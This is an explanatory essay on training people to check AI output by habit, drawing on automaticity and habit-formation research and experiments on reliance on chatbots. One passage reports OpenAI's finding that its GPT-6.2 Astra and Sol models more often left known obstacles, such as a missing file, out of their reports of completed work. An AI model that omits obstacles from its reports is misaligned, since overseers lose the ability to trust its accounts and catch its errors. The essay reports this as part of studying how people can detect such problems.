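# Training people to check AI output by habit, and what cognitive offloading to AI costs

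## What checking AI output involves, and why people want it to be automatic

Critical evaluation of AI output means judging whether it is true, complete and fit for its purpose, and then acting on that judgement. Chatbots commonly display a small reminder to do this, but checking takes effort, and people who agree they should do it often don't. One proposed remedy is to train people until they check by habit, as drivers glance in the mirror. This raises the questions of whether such training can work and what people lose when they hand their thinking to AI. Checking is itself a kind of thinking, so people can hand that over too.

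### One check from start to finish

Suppose a volunteer at a community centre asks a chatbot to summarise how to register to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, and plans to print the answer as a leaflet. The summary is clear and mostly right, but it gives a registration deadline later than the real one. This scenario is invented, but Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, did give deadlines that were too late for that district, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the US broadcaster NPR. A wrong date looks just like a right one, so a reader who trusted it could miss the chance to register.

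A check is one act of critical evaluation, and it has three parts. The trigger is what starts the check. In this example, the volunteer notices a date in a text she is about to hand out. The routine is the set of steps she then takes: she opens the state's election website, finds the deadline and compares it with the date in the text. The verdict is her decision to accept, correct or reject the output, and here she corrects the date.

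Any of these parts can fail even if the others work. Without a trigger, the volunteer sends the leaflet to the printer unread. With a weak routine, she might ask the same chatbot whether it is sure, which gives her no independent evidence. Even with a good routine, she might see the official date and reach a bad verdict because she assumes the chatbot has newer information.

That last mistake is an example of automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Complacency means monitoring a usually reliable machine less than its real error rate warrants. A volunteer who has printed twenty correct leaflets and no longer looks at the dates may be complacent even if the twenty-first is also correct. Overreliance means accepting wrong AI output or using AI where one should not. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) note in *The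 Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* that a person can also fall short without overrelying, by settling for a correct but poor answer while barely considering whether it is good enough.

Cognitive offloading is using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. A shopping list does this for memory, and the volunteer did it when she relied on a chatbot to read the election rules. Offloading isn't wrong in itself, and any harm would appear in unaided performance, meaning how well a person does without the AI. If the volunteer once knew how to look up election rules and no longer can, she has undergone deskilling, the loss of a skill she already had. A student who has always asked a chatbot may never have acquired that skill, which is a different problem and needs different evidence because there is no earlier ability to compare against.

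### What "automatic" can mean

Psychologists distinguish automatic processes, which run with little effort, attention or intention, from controlled processes, which need all three. Reading a familiar word is automatic for a practised reader, while comparing a leaflet line by line with an official page is controlled, and a tired or hurried person is likely to drop it. A habit is a behaviour that a familiar situation triggers without a fresh decision, because the person has repeated it there. A habit can start a controlled process. The volunteer may open the election website without deliberating when she sees a date, but then have to read the page with full attention. How automatic a check can become therefore depends on the part of the check, and on conditions that psychologists have studied mostly outside AI use.

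People who talk of "automating" evaluation may mean any of three different things. The first is that a person starts a check without deciding to, as when the volunteer sees a date and goes to the official site. The second is that a person senses errors without searching for them, as when a county clerk with years of experience glances at the leaflet and the deadline looks wrong. The third is that a machine does the check. For example, an AI checker (an AI tool that verifies claims or another AI's output) could compare every date with the state's website.

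A habit of starting checks needs a recognisable occasion, and the person still has to do the checking. Sensing errors requires knowledge of the subject, so the clerk's ability to spot wrong election dates will not help her with a tax table. An AI checker spares the person most of the work, but someone has to know how often it is wrong, and using it is also a form of offloading. The following sections cover the habit of starting a check, training in what to look for, the costs of offloading, and then the use of AI checkers.

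### Errors that remain in late 2026

The Michigan deadline error was not isolated. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers copied their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions to reflect what voters really ask. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in the October sample were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact. In 5.9%, the error could lead a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

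The rates varied widely by product. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions contained false or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that the ordinary web version gave comparable results, according to the same article. Gardner concluded that the platform mattered more than the question. Someone who uses only one chatbot can therefore tell little from the wording of a question about how far to trust the answer.

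These figures also help explain why people stop checking. At an error rate of 13.9%, a voter who checks every answer finds nothing wrong about six times in seven, and meets a seriously misleading answer about once in seventeen. Most checks therefore seem, in hindsight, like wasted time. In the opinion piece *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, Stein grants that skipping them is not irrational, since verifying an answer can easily take longer than generating it. The reason to check is that an occasional answer does harm, but this is hard to appreciate when deciding whether to check a single answer.

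Omissions are harder to check than errors such as a wrong date, which a reader can see on the page and compare with another source. In November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, two models that can carry out long pieces of work by themselves and then report on what they did. Both performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its makers intend. However, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation, that they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. An obstacle might be as ordinary as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, made such omissions much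 less frequent.

If a manager asks one of these models to reconcile a year's invoices and the file for March is missing, the model may report a total without mentioning the gap. Every sentence in the report may be true and the arithmetic may be right, so a careful reader could reread it many times without finding a fault. To catch the omission, the manager has to check the folder of invoices or the log of what the model did. As Stein writes, "Nothing feels wrong, so nothing triggers review." OpenAI's results come from its own tests and do not show how often such omissions happen in everyday use. But the possibility alone limits how much people can catch by learning to spot faults in the text. Because a reader may never feel suspicious, the trigger for a check has to be an event, such as the arrival of a finished report.

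### How much checking people say they do

Lee and colleagues give the most detailed account of checking at work. They surveyed 319 people in a wide range of occupations who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each person described three real uses. After removing vague and duplicate entries, the researchers had 936 examples, and workers reported having thought critically in 555 of them (59%). When asked what that involved, 125 of the 319 described testing the output against plain criteria, such as whether code ran or a text met a client's requirements, and 114 described comparing it with an outside source. A nurse, for example, checked a leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines.

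The workers were less likely to report critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more likely to when they were more confident in themselves. They rated their confidence for each task on a five-point scale. Each additional point of confidence in the AI went with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking (the logistic regression coefficient was −0.69, and e^−0.69 is about 0.5). Each additional point of confidence in their own ability to do the task went with about 30% higher odds, and each additional point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the output went with about 36% higher odds, though the statistical evidence for these two is weaker. General trust in generative AI showed no relation to reported critical thinking after controlling for confidence in the particular task. Whether people were creating something, looking for information or asking for advice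 showed no relation either.

This pattern is much of the reason people want checks to be automatic. If people check only when they doubt the AI, they will check less as it becomes more reliable, and they will no longer be looking for the errors that remain. A habit triggered by seeing a date or a finished report would not depend on doubt. The survey gives slight support for this idea, since workers who scored higher on a general tendency to reflect on their work also reported more critical thinking with AI. But that tendency is broad and self-rated, so the result is little evidence of whether training can produce a specific habit.

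Many of the workers' reasons for not thinking critically concern the trigger for a check. Trust in the AI or reliance on it was a reason for 83 people, and 55 considered the task too trivial. One, who had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional, wrote "I just never thought about it". A lack of time, which 44 people mentioned, can prevent a check from starting or cut the routine short; a sales representative with a daily quota did not "have much room to ponder over the result". Other reasons concern the routine itself. Inspecting the output was difficult for 58 people, often because they did not know the subject, and 72 had difficulty improving a response, so they could decide that it needed correcting and be unable to correct it. A habit might help the person who never thought of checking, but it would do little for someone who cannot tell a good translation from a bad one.

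Evaluation is also where AI saves the least effort. Workers reported that understanding and organising information took less effort with AI in 79% of the examples that involved it, compared with 55% for evaluating and quality-checking. In about 16% of examples, evaluation took more effort than it would have without AI.

The share of uses that involved a real check may well be lower than 59%, because Lee and colleagues counted as critical thinking several activities that are not checks, such as setting a goal and rewording a prompt. The researchers also showed participants examples of critical thinking beforehand, such as verifying code and checking the tone of an email, to help them recognise it in their own work. Some participants confused less effort in general with less effort in thinking critically. The researchers did not test whether the outputs were right, and a worker who skipped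 a check on an easy task may have judged the AI correctly. The study's design also cannot establish cause. Confidence may reduce checking, or people who seldom check may stay confident because they seldom find errors.

Surveys have a more basic problem in measuring automatic checking, because people report what they notice themselves doing. When asked about critical thinking, someone who glances at every figure without thinking about it might answer "no", while someone who remembers one laborious check might answer "yes".

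Records of behaviour don't depend on people remembering what they did. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) used automated classifiers to look for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in January 2026. About 12% of the conversations produced an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. At the outset of these conversations, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal than in other conversations, and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the model's reasoning.

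Polish may be the cause, since people may be less likely to question work that looks finished. Anthropic offers other explanations that the data cannot rule out. People may have been designing things for which factual precision mattered little, or they may have checked the work outside the conversation by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. The last explanation should be taken seriously because, when Anthropic separately asked 129 participants in its Claude Academy how they judged Claude's work, checking usually meant verifying it against something external, which a chat log can miss. Like many of the surveyed workers, these participants named lack of expertise in the subject as the biggest barrier. They also said they had formed new checking habits after catching errors too late.

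In conversations where users built on earlier replies and refined them, they were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to identify missing context as in conversations where they moved on after the first response. These figures are not enough reason to advise people to keep talking to the chatbot, because a difficult task could produce both the long exchange and the questions, and asking Claude about its reasoning is a weaker check than looking at the election website. The logs also don't show whether users questioned the replies that deserved it. To measure discernment, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones rather than greater suspicion of all of them, a researcher has to know in advance where the errors are.

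## Deciding which part of a check can become automatic

Practice makes some mental work fast and nearly effortless, but leaves other work about as hard as before. This matters for checking because the trigger, the routine and the verdict each require something different from a person. Psychologists ran the basic experiments in the 1970s and 1980s with people who searched for letters on a screen or did unusual sums, so applying the results to checking AI output takes some argument.

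### Practice with fixed and with changing targets

In *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, Shiffrin and Schneider (1977) had people search for characters in a rapid series of displays. In each trial, the person memorised up to four characters, then watched twenty displays of up to four characters each and responded on seeing a memorised one. Memorised characters that appeared in a display were called targets, and the other characters were called distractors.

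Performance depended most on whether a character's role as target or distractor stayed fixed from trial to trial. Under consistent mapping, a character that is a target on one trial is never a distractor on another, as when someone always looks for digits among consonants. Under varied mapping the roles change, so J may be a target on one trial and a distractor on a later one. With consistent mapping, people found any of four possible targets about as easily as a single one, and adding characters to the display hardly affected their performance. With varied mapping, they missed more targets as the number of characters grew, and even the easiest varied condition was harder than the hardest consistent one.

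To follow the change as it happened, the researchers trained four newcomers to look for consonants from one half of the alphabet among consonants from the other half. Each display lasted a fifth of a second. Over the first 1,500 trials, the newcomers went from catching just over 50% of targets to catching about 90%, and false alarms fell from about 12% to 3%. For the first 600 trials or so, they silently rehearsed the letters they were looking for. After that, they noticed that they had stopped rehearsing and were only glancing at the list.

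The experimenters then swapped the targets and distractors, and the participants did worse than they had as complete beginners. They had first needed about 900 trials to reach 90%, and now they needed about 2,100. A swap hurt performance even more among people who had done roughly 20,000 trials in earlier experiments. They caught both of two targets about 80% of the time before the swap and about 20% afterwards, with almost no recovery over nearly 1,600 further trials. All of them had predicted that the swap would make no difference, but their attention still jumped to the old targets and they could not stop it.

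Varied practice helped a little. Four other people practised under varied mapping for 24 sessions of about an hour. They improved, then levelled off for the last ten sessions. In one condition, the letters formed two fixed groups, and each whole group switched between being targets and distractors. Participants in that condition learned to search for "any letter of that group", and searching for four possible targets became no harder than searching for two. The search still took attention but became more efficient.

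For someone checking AI output, a date in a text about to go out can work like a consistent target if the checker always responds to it by opening the official source. A smooth, confident sentence is more like the letter J under varied mapping, because it can be right in one answer and wrong in the next. The swap also suggests a risk in learning what errors look like, since a reader who has spent a year treating clumsy wording as the sign of a mistake may keep looking at clumsy passages after mistakes start appearing in polished ones.

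### Remembering answers instead of working them out

*Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) helps explain why consistency matters so much. A child first adds 3 and 4 by counting on her fingers, but after enough sums she remembers the answer is 7. In Logan's theory, people store every encounter with a problem as a separate memory, along with their response. When the problem comes up again, those memories race against the step-by-step method, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. The method does not get faster, but the number of memories grows until one of them nearly always wins. Logan calls performance automatic when it relies on retrieving answers directly from memory.

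The race also accounts for the familiar shape of a learning curve, with large gains early and small ones later. With more memories in the race, the fastest tends to be faster, but each new one is less likely to beat the best so far. The result is the power law of practice:

RT = a + b × N^(−c)

RT is the response time, N is how many times the person has met the problem, a is the fastest time practice can reach, b is the extra time practice can remove, and c sets how quickly practice removes it.

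Logan fitted this curve to a task called alphabet arithmetic, in which people judge whether an equation such as A + 2 = C is true. Beginners count forward through the alphabet. For true equations that add 2, he found a = 384 milliseconds, b = 2,052 and c = 0.317. The formula gives 384 + 2,052 milliseconds, or about 2.4 seconds, for the first encounter. For the tenth, 10^(−0.317) is about 0.48, so the time is 384 + 989 milliseconds, or about 1.4 seconds. For the seventy-second, it is about 0.9 seconds. The first nine repetitions save about a second, and the next 62 save less than half a second.

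The participants saw 80 such problems 72 times each over twelve sessions. Beginners typically take 400 to 500 milliseconds longer for each additional letter they have to count. By the twelfth session, the participants took almost no extra time per letter. In the thirteenth, they switched to letters from the half of the alphabet they had not practised, and the extra time rose back to about 400 milliseconds per letter. The twelve sessions had taught them the answers to the 80 problems but had barely improved their ability to count through the alphabet.

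The psychologist Timothy Rickard disputes the theory. In two experiments with similar made-up arithmetic, he found that the power law did not fit the whole learning curve, though it did fit calculated answers and remembered answers separately. Logan's own curves for the hardest problems also had a kink, at about the point where several participants began using mnemonics. But Rickard also found that people relied entirely on memory by about their sixtieth encounter with a problem, and that what they learned was highly specific to the problems they had practised. His agreement with Logan about memory and specificity matters more for checking than the exact shape of the curve.

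This explains how the county clerk can glance at the leaflet and see that the deadline is wrong. She has met the right date so often that she remembers it before she looks anything up. The same memory could mislead her if the legislature moved the deadline, because the old date would still come to mind first. Most of what a chatbot writes is new to the person reading it, so they can't recall whether it is right. But the same kinds of item, such as dates, quotations and doses, recur from one text to the next, and a person can learn to take a set first step whenever one appears.

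For a check to become automatic, the person also has to ask the same question about an item each time. In another of Logan's experiments, people saw the same strings of letters repeatedly and judged either whether each was a word or whether it was pronounceable. Among people who began with the word question, those who alternated between the two questions gained less speed from repetition than those who kept to one. The difference was less clear among people who began with the pronunciation question. A trainee who asks of each citation "does this exist?" one day and "is this the best source?" the next may be practising two separate skills and getting half as much practice at each.

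These experiments do not show how many repetitions a check would need to become automatic. Logan suggests that letter search took thousands of trials partly because arrays of letters are hard to remember, and that people can show signs of responding automatically to a few memorable items within a single session. Separate evidence covers how many days a habit takes to form in ordinary life.

### Automatic in which respect

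So far "automatic" has covered several properties. Logan lists five that researchers had reported: automatic processing is fast, takes little effort, happens without intention, follows a set pattern and occurs outside awareness. Psychologists were already arguing over whether these properties always occur together, and there was good evidence that some can occur without the others.

In the Stroop task, a person names the colour of the ink in which a word is printed. If the word BLUE appears in red ink, saying "red" takes longer, because the person reads the word without meaning to. Reading therefore seems automatic in the sense of being unintended, but it can still depend on attention. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Avishai Henik, which Logan reviews, a colour word interfered much more when people had to name its own ink colour than when it was printed in black beside the coloured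 word. They did not intend to read the colour word in either case, but the interference depended heavily on where their attention was. Other researchers made the interference disappear by changing what people did with the distracting word.

A check can likewise start unintentionally and then lead into a comparison that may take full attention. If a manager approves a report in two seconds, an observer cannot tell from the speed alone whether he recognised a sound report or did not look. The question of whether a check is automatic therefore needs to be split into narrower ones. Does the check start without the person deciding to start it? Does it still happen when the person is busy with something else, which a researcher can test by adding a second task? How long does it take? Can the person hold it back when it is out of place?

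Not all of these properties are welcome in every part of a check. A trainer hopes people will start checking without intending to. But if they also accept the output without intending to or noticing that they have, their acceptance is hard to distinguish from automation bias. Logan gives the example of a driver so deep in conversation that he drives skillfully to the office when he was supposed to be going to a restaurant.

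### When a trained hunch deserves trust

People might still learn to feel that something in an AI's answer is wrong. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), sets out when such feelings are reliable. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, and Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting faulty intuitions, but when they compared their views, they found that they mostly agreed.

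They start with a definition from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon: "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Something in the situation brings a stored pattern to mind, and the pattern supplies the answer. This recognition can be skilled under two conditions. The situation must offer regular cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what the person is trying to judge, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A burning building that is about to collapse very probably gives early signs, and a fire commander soon learns whether he read them correctly. Public information about a company gives hardly any sign of where its share price will go, so a trader's hunches about the price aren't trustworthy even after decades of experience.

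People feel confident when the information in front of them is coherent, even if it is poor, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is an unreliable guide to whether an intuition is right. This is a problem for readers of AI output because a chatbot's answer is usually very coherent. Kahneman and Klein recommend looking at the setting in which someone made the judgement and at that person's history of learning in that setting.

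AI errors vary in how well they meet that standard. A citation that leads to no existing article meets both conditions, because the reader can look it up and get a plain result within seconds. Code that fails to run is similar. The late registration deadline in the volunteer's leaflet meets neither condition, because a wrong date looks like a right one and she may never hear from the voter who missed the real deadline. The report that doesn't mention a missing file is worse still, because it gives the reader nothing to notice. Finding out whether the errors between these extremes form patterns that someone could teach requires evidence about AI users.

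Missing feedback slows learning, and it can also teach people the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein call settings that teach the wrong lesson "wicked environments", a term they borrow from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. His example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. The volunteer's situation is milder but somewhat similar. She prints twenty leaflets, hears no complaint, and takes the silence as proof that the answers were good. This could make her more confident in the chatbot without making her any better at judging it. By contrast, the people in Anthropic's interviews who formed new checking habits did so after they discovered errors, though they caught them too late.

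A person's skill can also cover less than they expect. Auditors may be expert with firm figures such as unpaid invoices but much weaker at noticing signs of fraud, and Kahneman and Klein believe such uneven skill is typical of professionals. A researcher's ability to spot invented references at a glance gives her no reason to trust her feeling that a summary represents the article fairly.

### How far training can improve first answers

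The most encouraging evidence comes from experiments on a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents, but most people think of 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Many students at selective universities get it wrong, although it needs only secondary-school algebra.

Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021), in *From bias to sound intuiting*, asked whether a short explanation helps people correct their first thought or changes the first thought itself. Participants answered each problem twice. They had to give the first answer within eight seconds while holding a pattern of crosses in memory, which left little room to work anything out. People without a time limit typically need more than 30 seconds to solve the puzzle correctly. The second answer had no time limit. Between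 two blocks of problems, the training group tried three versions of the puzzle and read a brief explanation after each. The control group tried the same three without explanations.

In their second study, which analyzed 90 people, correct first answers rose from 8.3% to about 54% in the training group and from 5.2% to about 11% in the control group. With unlimited time, the trained group reached about 63%, so most of the improvement already appeared in the hurried first answers. The explanations took less than five minutes in total.

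The researchers mixed in problems where the obvious answer is correct, such as one that gives a total of 150 pens and pencils, of which 100 are pens, and asks for the number of pencils. Participants' first answers to these were right about 94% of the time, so they had not simply become suspicious of every easy answer. A trainer of checkers would want this kind of discernment, although the researchers tested it on only one type of puzzle.

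About a third of the trained group still gave wrong answers after training, but they became less sure of themselves. On first answers, the gap between their confidence on the easy problems and on the ones they got wrong widened from 4.6 to 29.7 percentage points, compared with 4.5 to 11.6 in the control group. An earlier study in the same series had not shown this reliably. If the result holds up, a short explanation may sometimes lead people who cannot yet find the right answer to doubt their wrong one, which could prompt them to check it.

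Two months later the researchers retested 34 of the 47 trained participants. This group had given correct first answers 6.4% of the time before training and 57.8% just after it. At the retest the figure was still 40%, and a second round of explanations raised it to 69.5%.

The training helped only with closely related problems. Trained people also improved on a puzzle with a bat and two balls, which has the same logic as the original but needs one more division. Their correct first answers rose by 22.7 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for people without training. But they gained nothing extra on other trick questions, such as what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place (it is second). Training also didn't help with simple arithmetic problems beyond the small gain from seeing them again. Boissin and colleagues suspect that trained intuition is narrow in general,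 because people learn to link one kind of problem to one operation. They propose giving people a set of short explanations, one for each type of problem.

Later experiments have used that format. In *Adieu Bias*, Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues trained 147 native French speakers on three tasks: the bat-and-ball problem, a task on base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is), and one on the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone). *Boosting debiasing* describes repeated training on the same three tasks with 120 adults, which the researchers tried because a single session leaves a sizeable group unimproved.

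Five minutes was enough because the participants had learned the necessary algebra at school and practised it for years, so the explanation only had to show them that it applied. A reader who knows how percentages work might learn just as quickly to be wary of an AI summary that confuses a rise of five percent with a rise of five percentage points. But no similar reminder will help someone judge a claim about drug interactions if she has never studied pharmacology.

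### The trigger, the routine and the verdict

Of the three parts, the trigger suits automatic processing best. A trainer can choose a visible cue that always means the same thing, such as a date, a citation or the arrival of a finished report, and tie it to one first step. The trainer can see immediately whether the person took that step, so feedback is easy to give. However, the person has to take the step every time the cue appears. Someone who opens the source only for dates that seem important is practising two responses to the same cue, which is close to varied mapping. Following the rule every time means that some checks will turn out to have been unnecessary.

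Only part of a check can become a fixed routine. The volunteer can go to the same website, find the same page and put the two dates side by side until she no longer has to plan these steps. Reading the page and comparing it with the leaflet will still need her attention, and a redesigned website would force her to think about the steps again. The experiment with fixed groups of letters suggests that good organisation can make the part that stays effortful easier. For example, looking for "any figure" is easier than trying to keep a dozen separate worries in mind. Kahneman and Klein point out that in very predictable tasks people fail through occasional lapses of attention and a machine may do better, so the most mechanical steps of a routine are also the ones to consider giving to software.

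Judging new content is poorly suited to becoming automatic. Whether an unfamiliar claim is true, complete and good enough for its purpose depends on facts that change with every output, and the cues that make an answer convincing appear in both good and bad answers. Practice can speed up judgments about content that recurs, like the clerk's deadline, or about a narrow type of mistake, like the one in the bat-and-ball puzzle.

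However, experts can sometimes judge hard cases automatically. A radiologist may see that a scan is abnormal before she can say why. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in intensive care units for newborns who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases worked out the signs they were using. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

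But those nurses had seen many sick infants, and in each case they eventually learned from the blood test or the course of the illness whether they had been right. Radiologists can learn in the same way when a biopsy or an operation shows whether they read a scan correctly. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may read as many outputs as a nurse sees infants, but rarely find out whether they were correct. To teach users the same way, a trainer would have to supply cases with known answers. Unlike a nurse's knowledge of infected newborns, what users learn may go out of date with the next model, which may make different mistakes, so the trainer would have to keep supplying new cases.

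## Making the start of a check a habit

Even people with no training start some checks, so a trainer needs to know how often they do and what changes that. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which people solved puzzles with help from a chatbot that researchers had set up to give some wrong answers.

### What people do without training

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania describe three experiments with 1,372 people in total. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and main analyses in advance. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles, such as the bat-and-ball problem, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Most participants could open a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o, use it as much as they liked, and then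 enter any answer they chose. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those who had a chatbot opened it on just over half of the questions. When they opened it, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People without a chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with one answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including the questions on which they never opened it. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 on a 100-point scale, compared with 65.3 for people without it. Their confidence did not reliably fall when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

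Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they took its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and found the right answer 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the question wrong 7.1% of the time.

The data don't fully support the label, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of by themselves. Someone who typed "10 cents" after reading it in the chat window may have arrived at it independently, or may have thought about the chatbot's reasoning and found it convincing. The fall in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a safer measure of the harm. It is still a large effect, with a wrong chatbot reducing the number of correct answers by nearly a third.

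In the second experiment, which had 485 participants, some people had only 30 seconds per question. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut correct answers from 46.9% to 32.6%. It made little difference to how often people followed wrong advice (74.6% without the limit and 72.3% with it). But among people who rejected the wrong advice, those with the limit were less likely to find the right answer themselves. The limit therefore harmed people's ability to carry out a check more clearly than their tendency to start one.

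The third experiment, with 450 people, tested a remedy. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. It also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so its members had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. Many people could evidently catch the errors but didn't try until they had a reason to, and training them to start a check by habit might help. However, even the paid group followed more than half of the wrong advice. The group also received payment and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

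Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied only the money. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose these questions because their chatbot almost always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a later experiment, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. Among people with the chatbot, these stakes raised the share of declined questions from 2% to 8%, compared with 32% among people with neither the chatbot nor the stakes. The stakes also led people to consult the chatbot less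 and to answer correctly a little more often (16% against 11%).

One of the experiments also measured confidence. With nothing at stake, people who could ask the chatbot were right only 10% of the time but had an average confidence of 75.9. People who could not ask it were right 28% of the time and had an average confidence of 29.6. Having an answer available seems to remove the feeling of not knowing, which might otherwise prompt someone to look something up. In the last experiment, the answer appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it, and people with no money at stake declined only 1% of the questions. This is another reason to tie the trigger for a check to an event rather than to a feeling of doubt.

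### Using AI does not teach people to check it

In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) found no sign that people become careful simply by using AI for long enough. They surveyed 299 students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics at five North American universities. Students who trusted generative AI more also used it more routinely. Those who used it more routinely reported less reflection on their coursework, less need to understand it and less critical thinking.

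The link was strongest for reflection. A student whose routine use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to score 0.66 standard deviations below average on reflection, 0.41 below on critical thinking and 0.21 below on the need to understand. (The paper prints a positive confidence interval for the last figure, presumably because the minus signs are missing.) The researchers found no significant difference in these links between junior and senior students, or between students with more and less experience of AI. Students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers used AI more, and that greater use was linked in turn to less reported reflection.

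These data come from a single survey in which students described themselves at one point in time. Students who dislike reflecting may be drawn to AI, rather than made less reflective by it. Its questions covered habits of mind in coursework generally, not whether students checked particular answers. The survey is weak evidence that AI use erodes reflection, but it does count against the assumption that students will become careful users without help.

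Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that routine use of AI builds a habit of handing it problems as soon as they come up. They did not test this directly, but it fits what psychologists know about habits, which is that people form them by repeating an action. Someone who keeps pasting unread replies into documents is therefore likely to make a habit of it.

### Building the trigger

In *What is habit and how can it be used to change real-world behaviour?* (2024), the psychologists Benjamin Gardner, Amanda Rebar and colleagues argue that the cue for a habit triggers only an impulse, which leads to action if no stronger impulse opposes it. A new habit of checking therefore has to compete with the old habit of pasting, which people have repeated for much longer. Gardner and colleagues recommend blocking the old response, for example by making it less convenient, while repeating the new one in its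 place. The volunteer with the voting leaflet could turn off any button that inserts the chatbot's text into her document.

Next, she needs to choose an event she can notice as her cue, such as having just copied text from the chatbot or, for an email, having just typed the recipient's address. People often resolve to check "before pasting" or "before sending", but the moment before an action is easy to miss.

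*How are habits formed* (Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known study of how habits develop in daily life. The researchers asked each participant to choose a cue, which had to be a noticeable event that happened exactly once a day, such as lunch. They avoided clock times because people have to keep watching for them. Avoiding them may matter less than the researchers thought. *Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), a review of 20 studies of health habits, describes an experiment that found no significant difference between cues based on time and cues based on routine. But a clock time would still be a poor cue for checking AI output, because the output can arrive at any hour.

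She then follows the cue with the same small action every time, such as opening the state's election website. Some evidence supports keeping the action small. In Lally and colleagues' study, people who chose an exercise habit took a median of 91 days to make it nearly as automatic as it would get, compared with 59 days for drinking and 65 for eating, although the groups were so small that the difference may be due to chance. Singh and colleagues found larger gains in habit strength for flossing than for diet, but they caution that the flossing programmes may have been better.

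The review also describes a study in which people formed stronger habits when they chose the behaviour themselves. This is awkward for an employer who wants everyone to make the same check. As a compromise, the employer could set the action and let each employee choose the cue.

The cue and the action then go into one sentence, such as "If I have copied text from the chatbot, then I open the election website." Psychologists call this kind of if-then plan an implementation intention. Because the volunteer has decided in advance when to check, she does not have to recognise the moment in the middle of her work. In one flossing study reviewed by Singh and colleagues, specific plans like this influenced whether people established the habit.

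It is harder to say how much a plan contributes. Singh and colleagues pooled 12 studies of habit programmes and found that habit scores rose by 0.69 standard deviations from start to finish. The results varied a great deal between studies, and some of the rise may have had other causes, because people were compared only with their own earlier scores. An earlier review that compared exercise programmes with control groups found a difference of 0.31. Both figures describe whole programmes, so neither measures the effect of an if-then plan alone. The programmes in Singh and colleagues' review used various combinations of planning, leaflets, text messages, counselling and self-monitoring.

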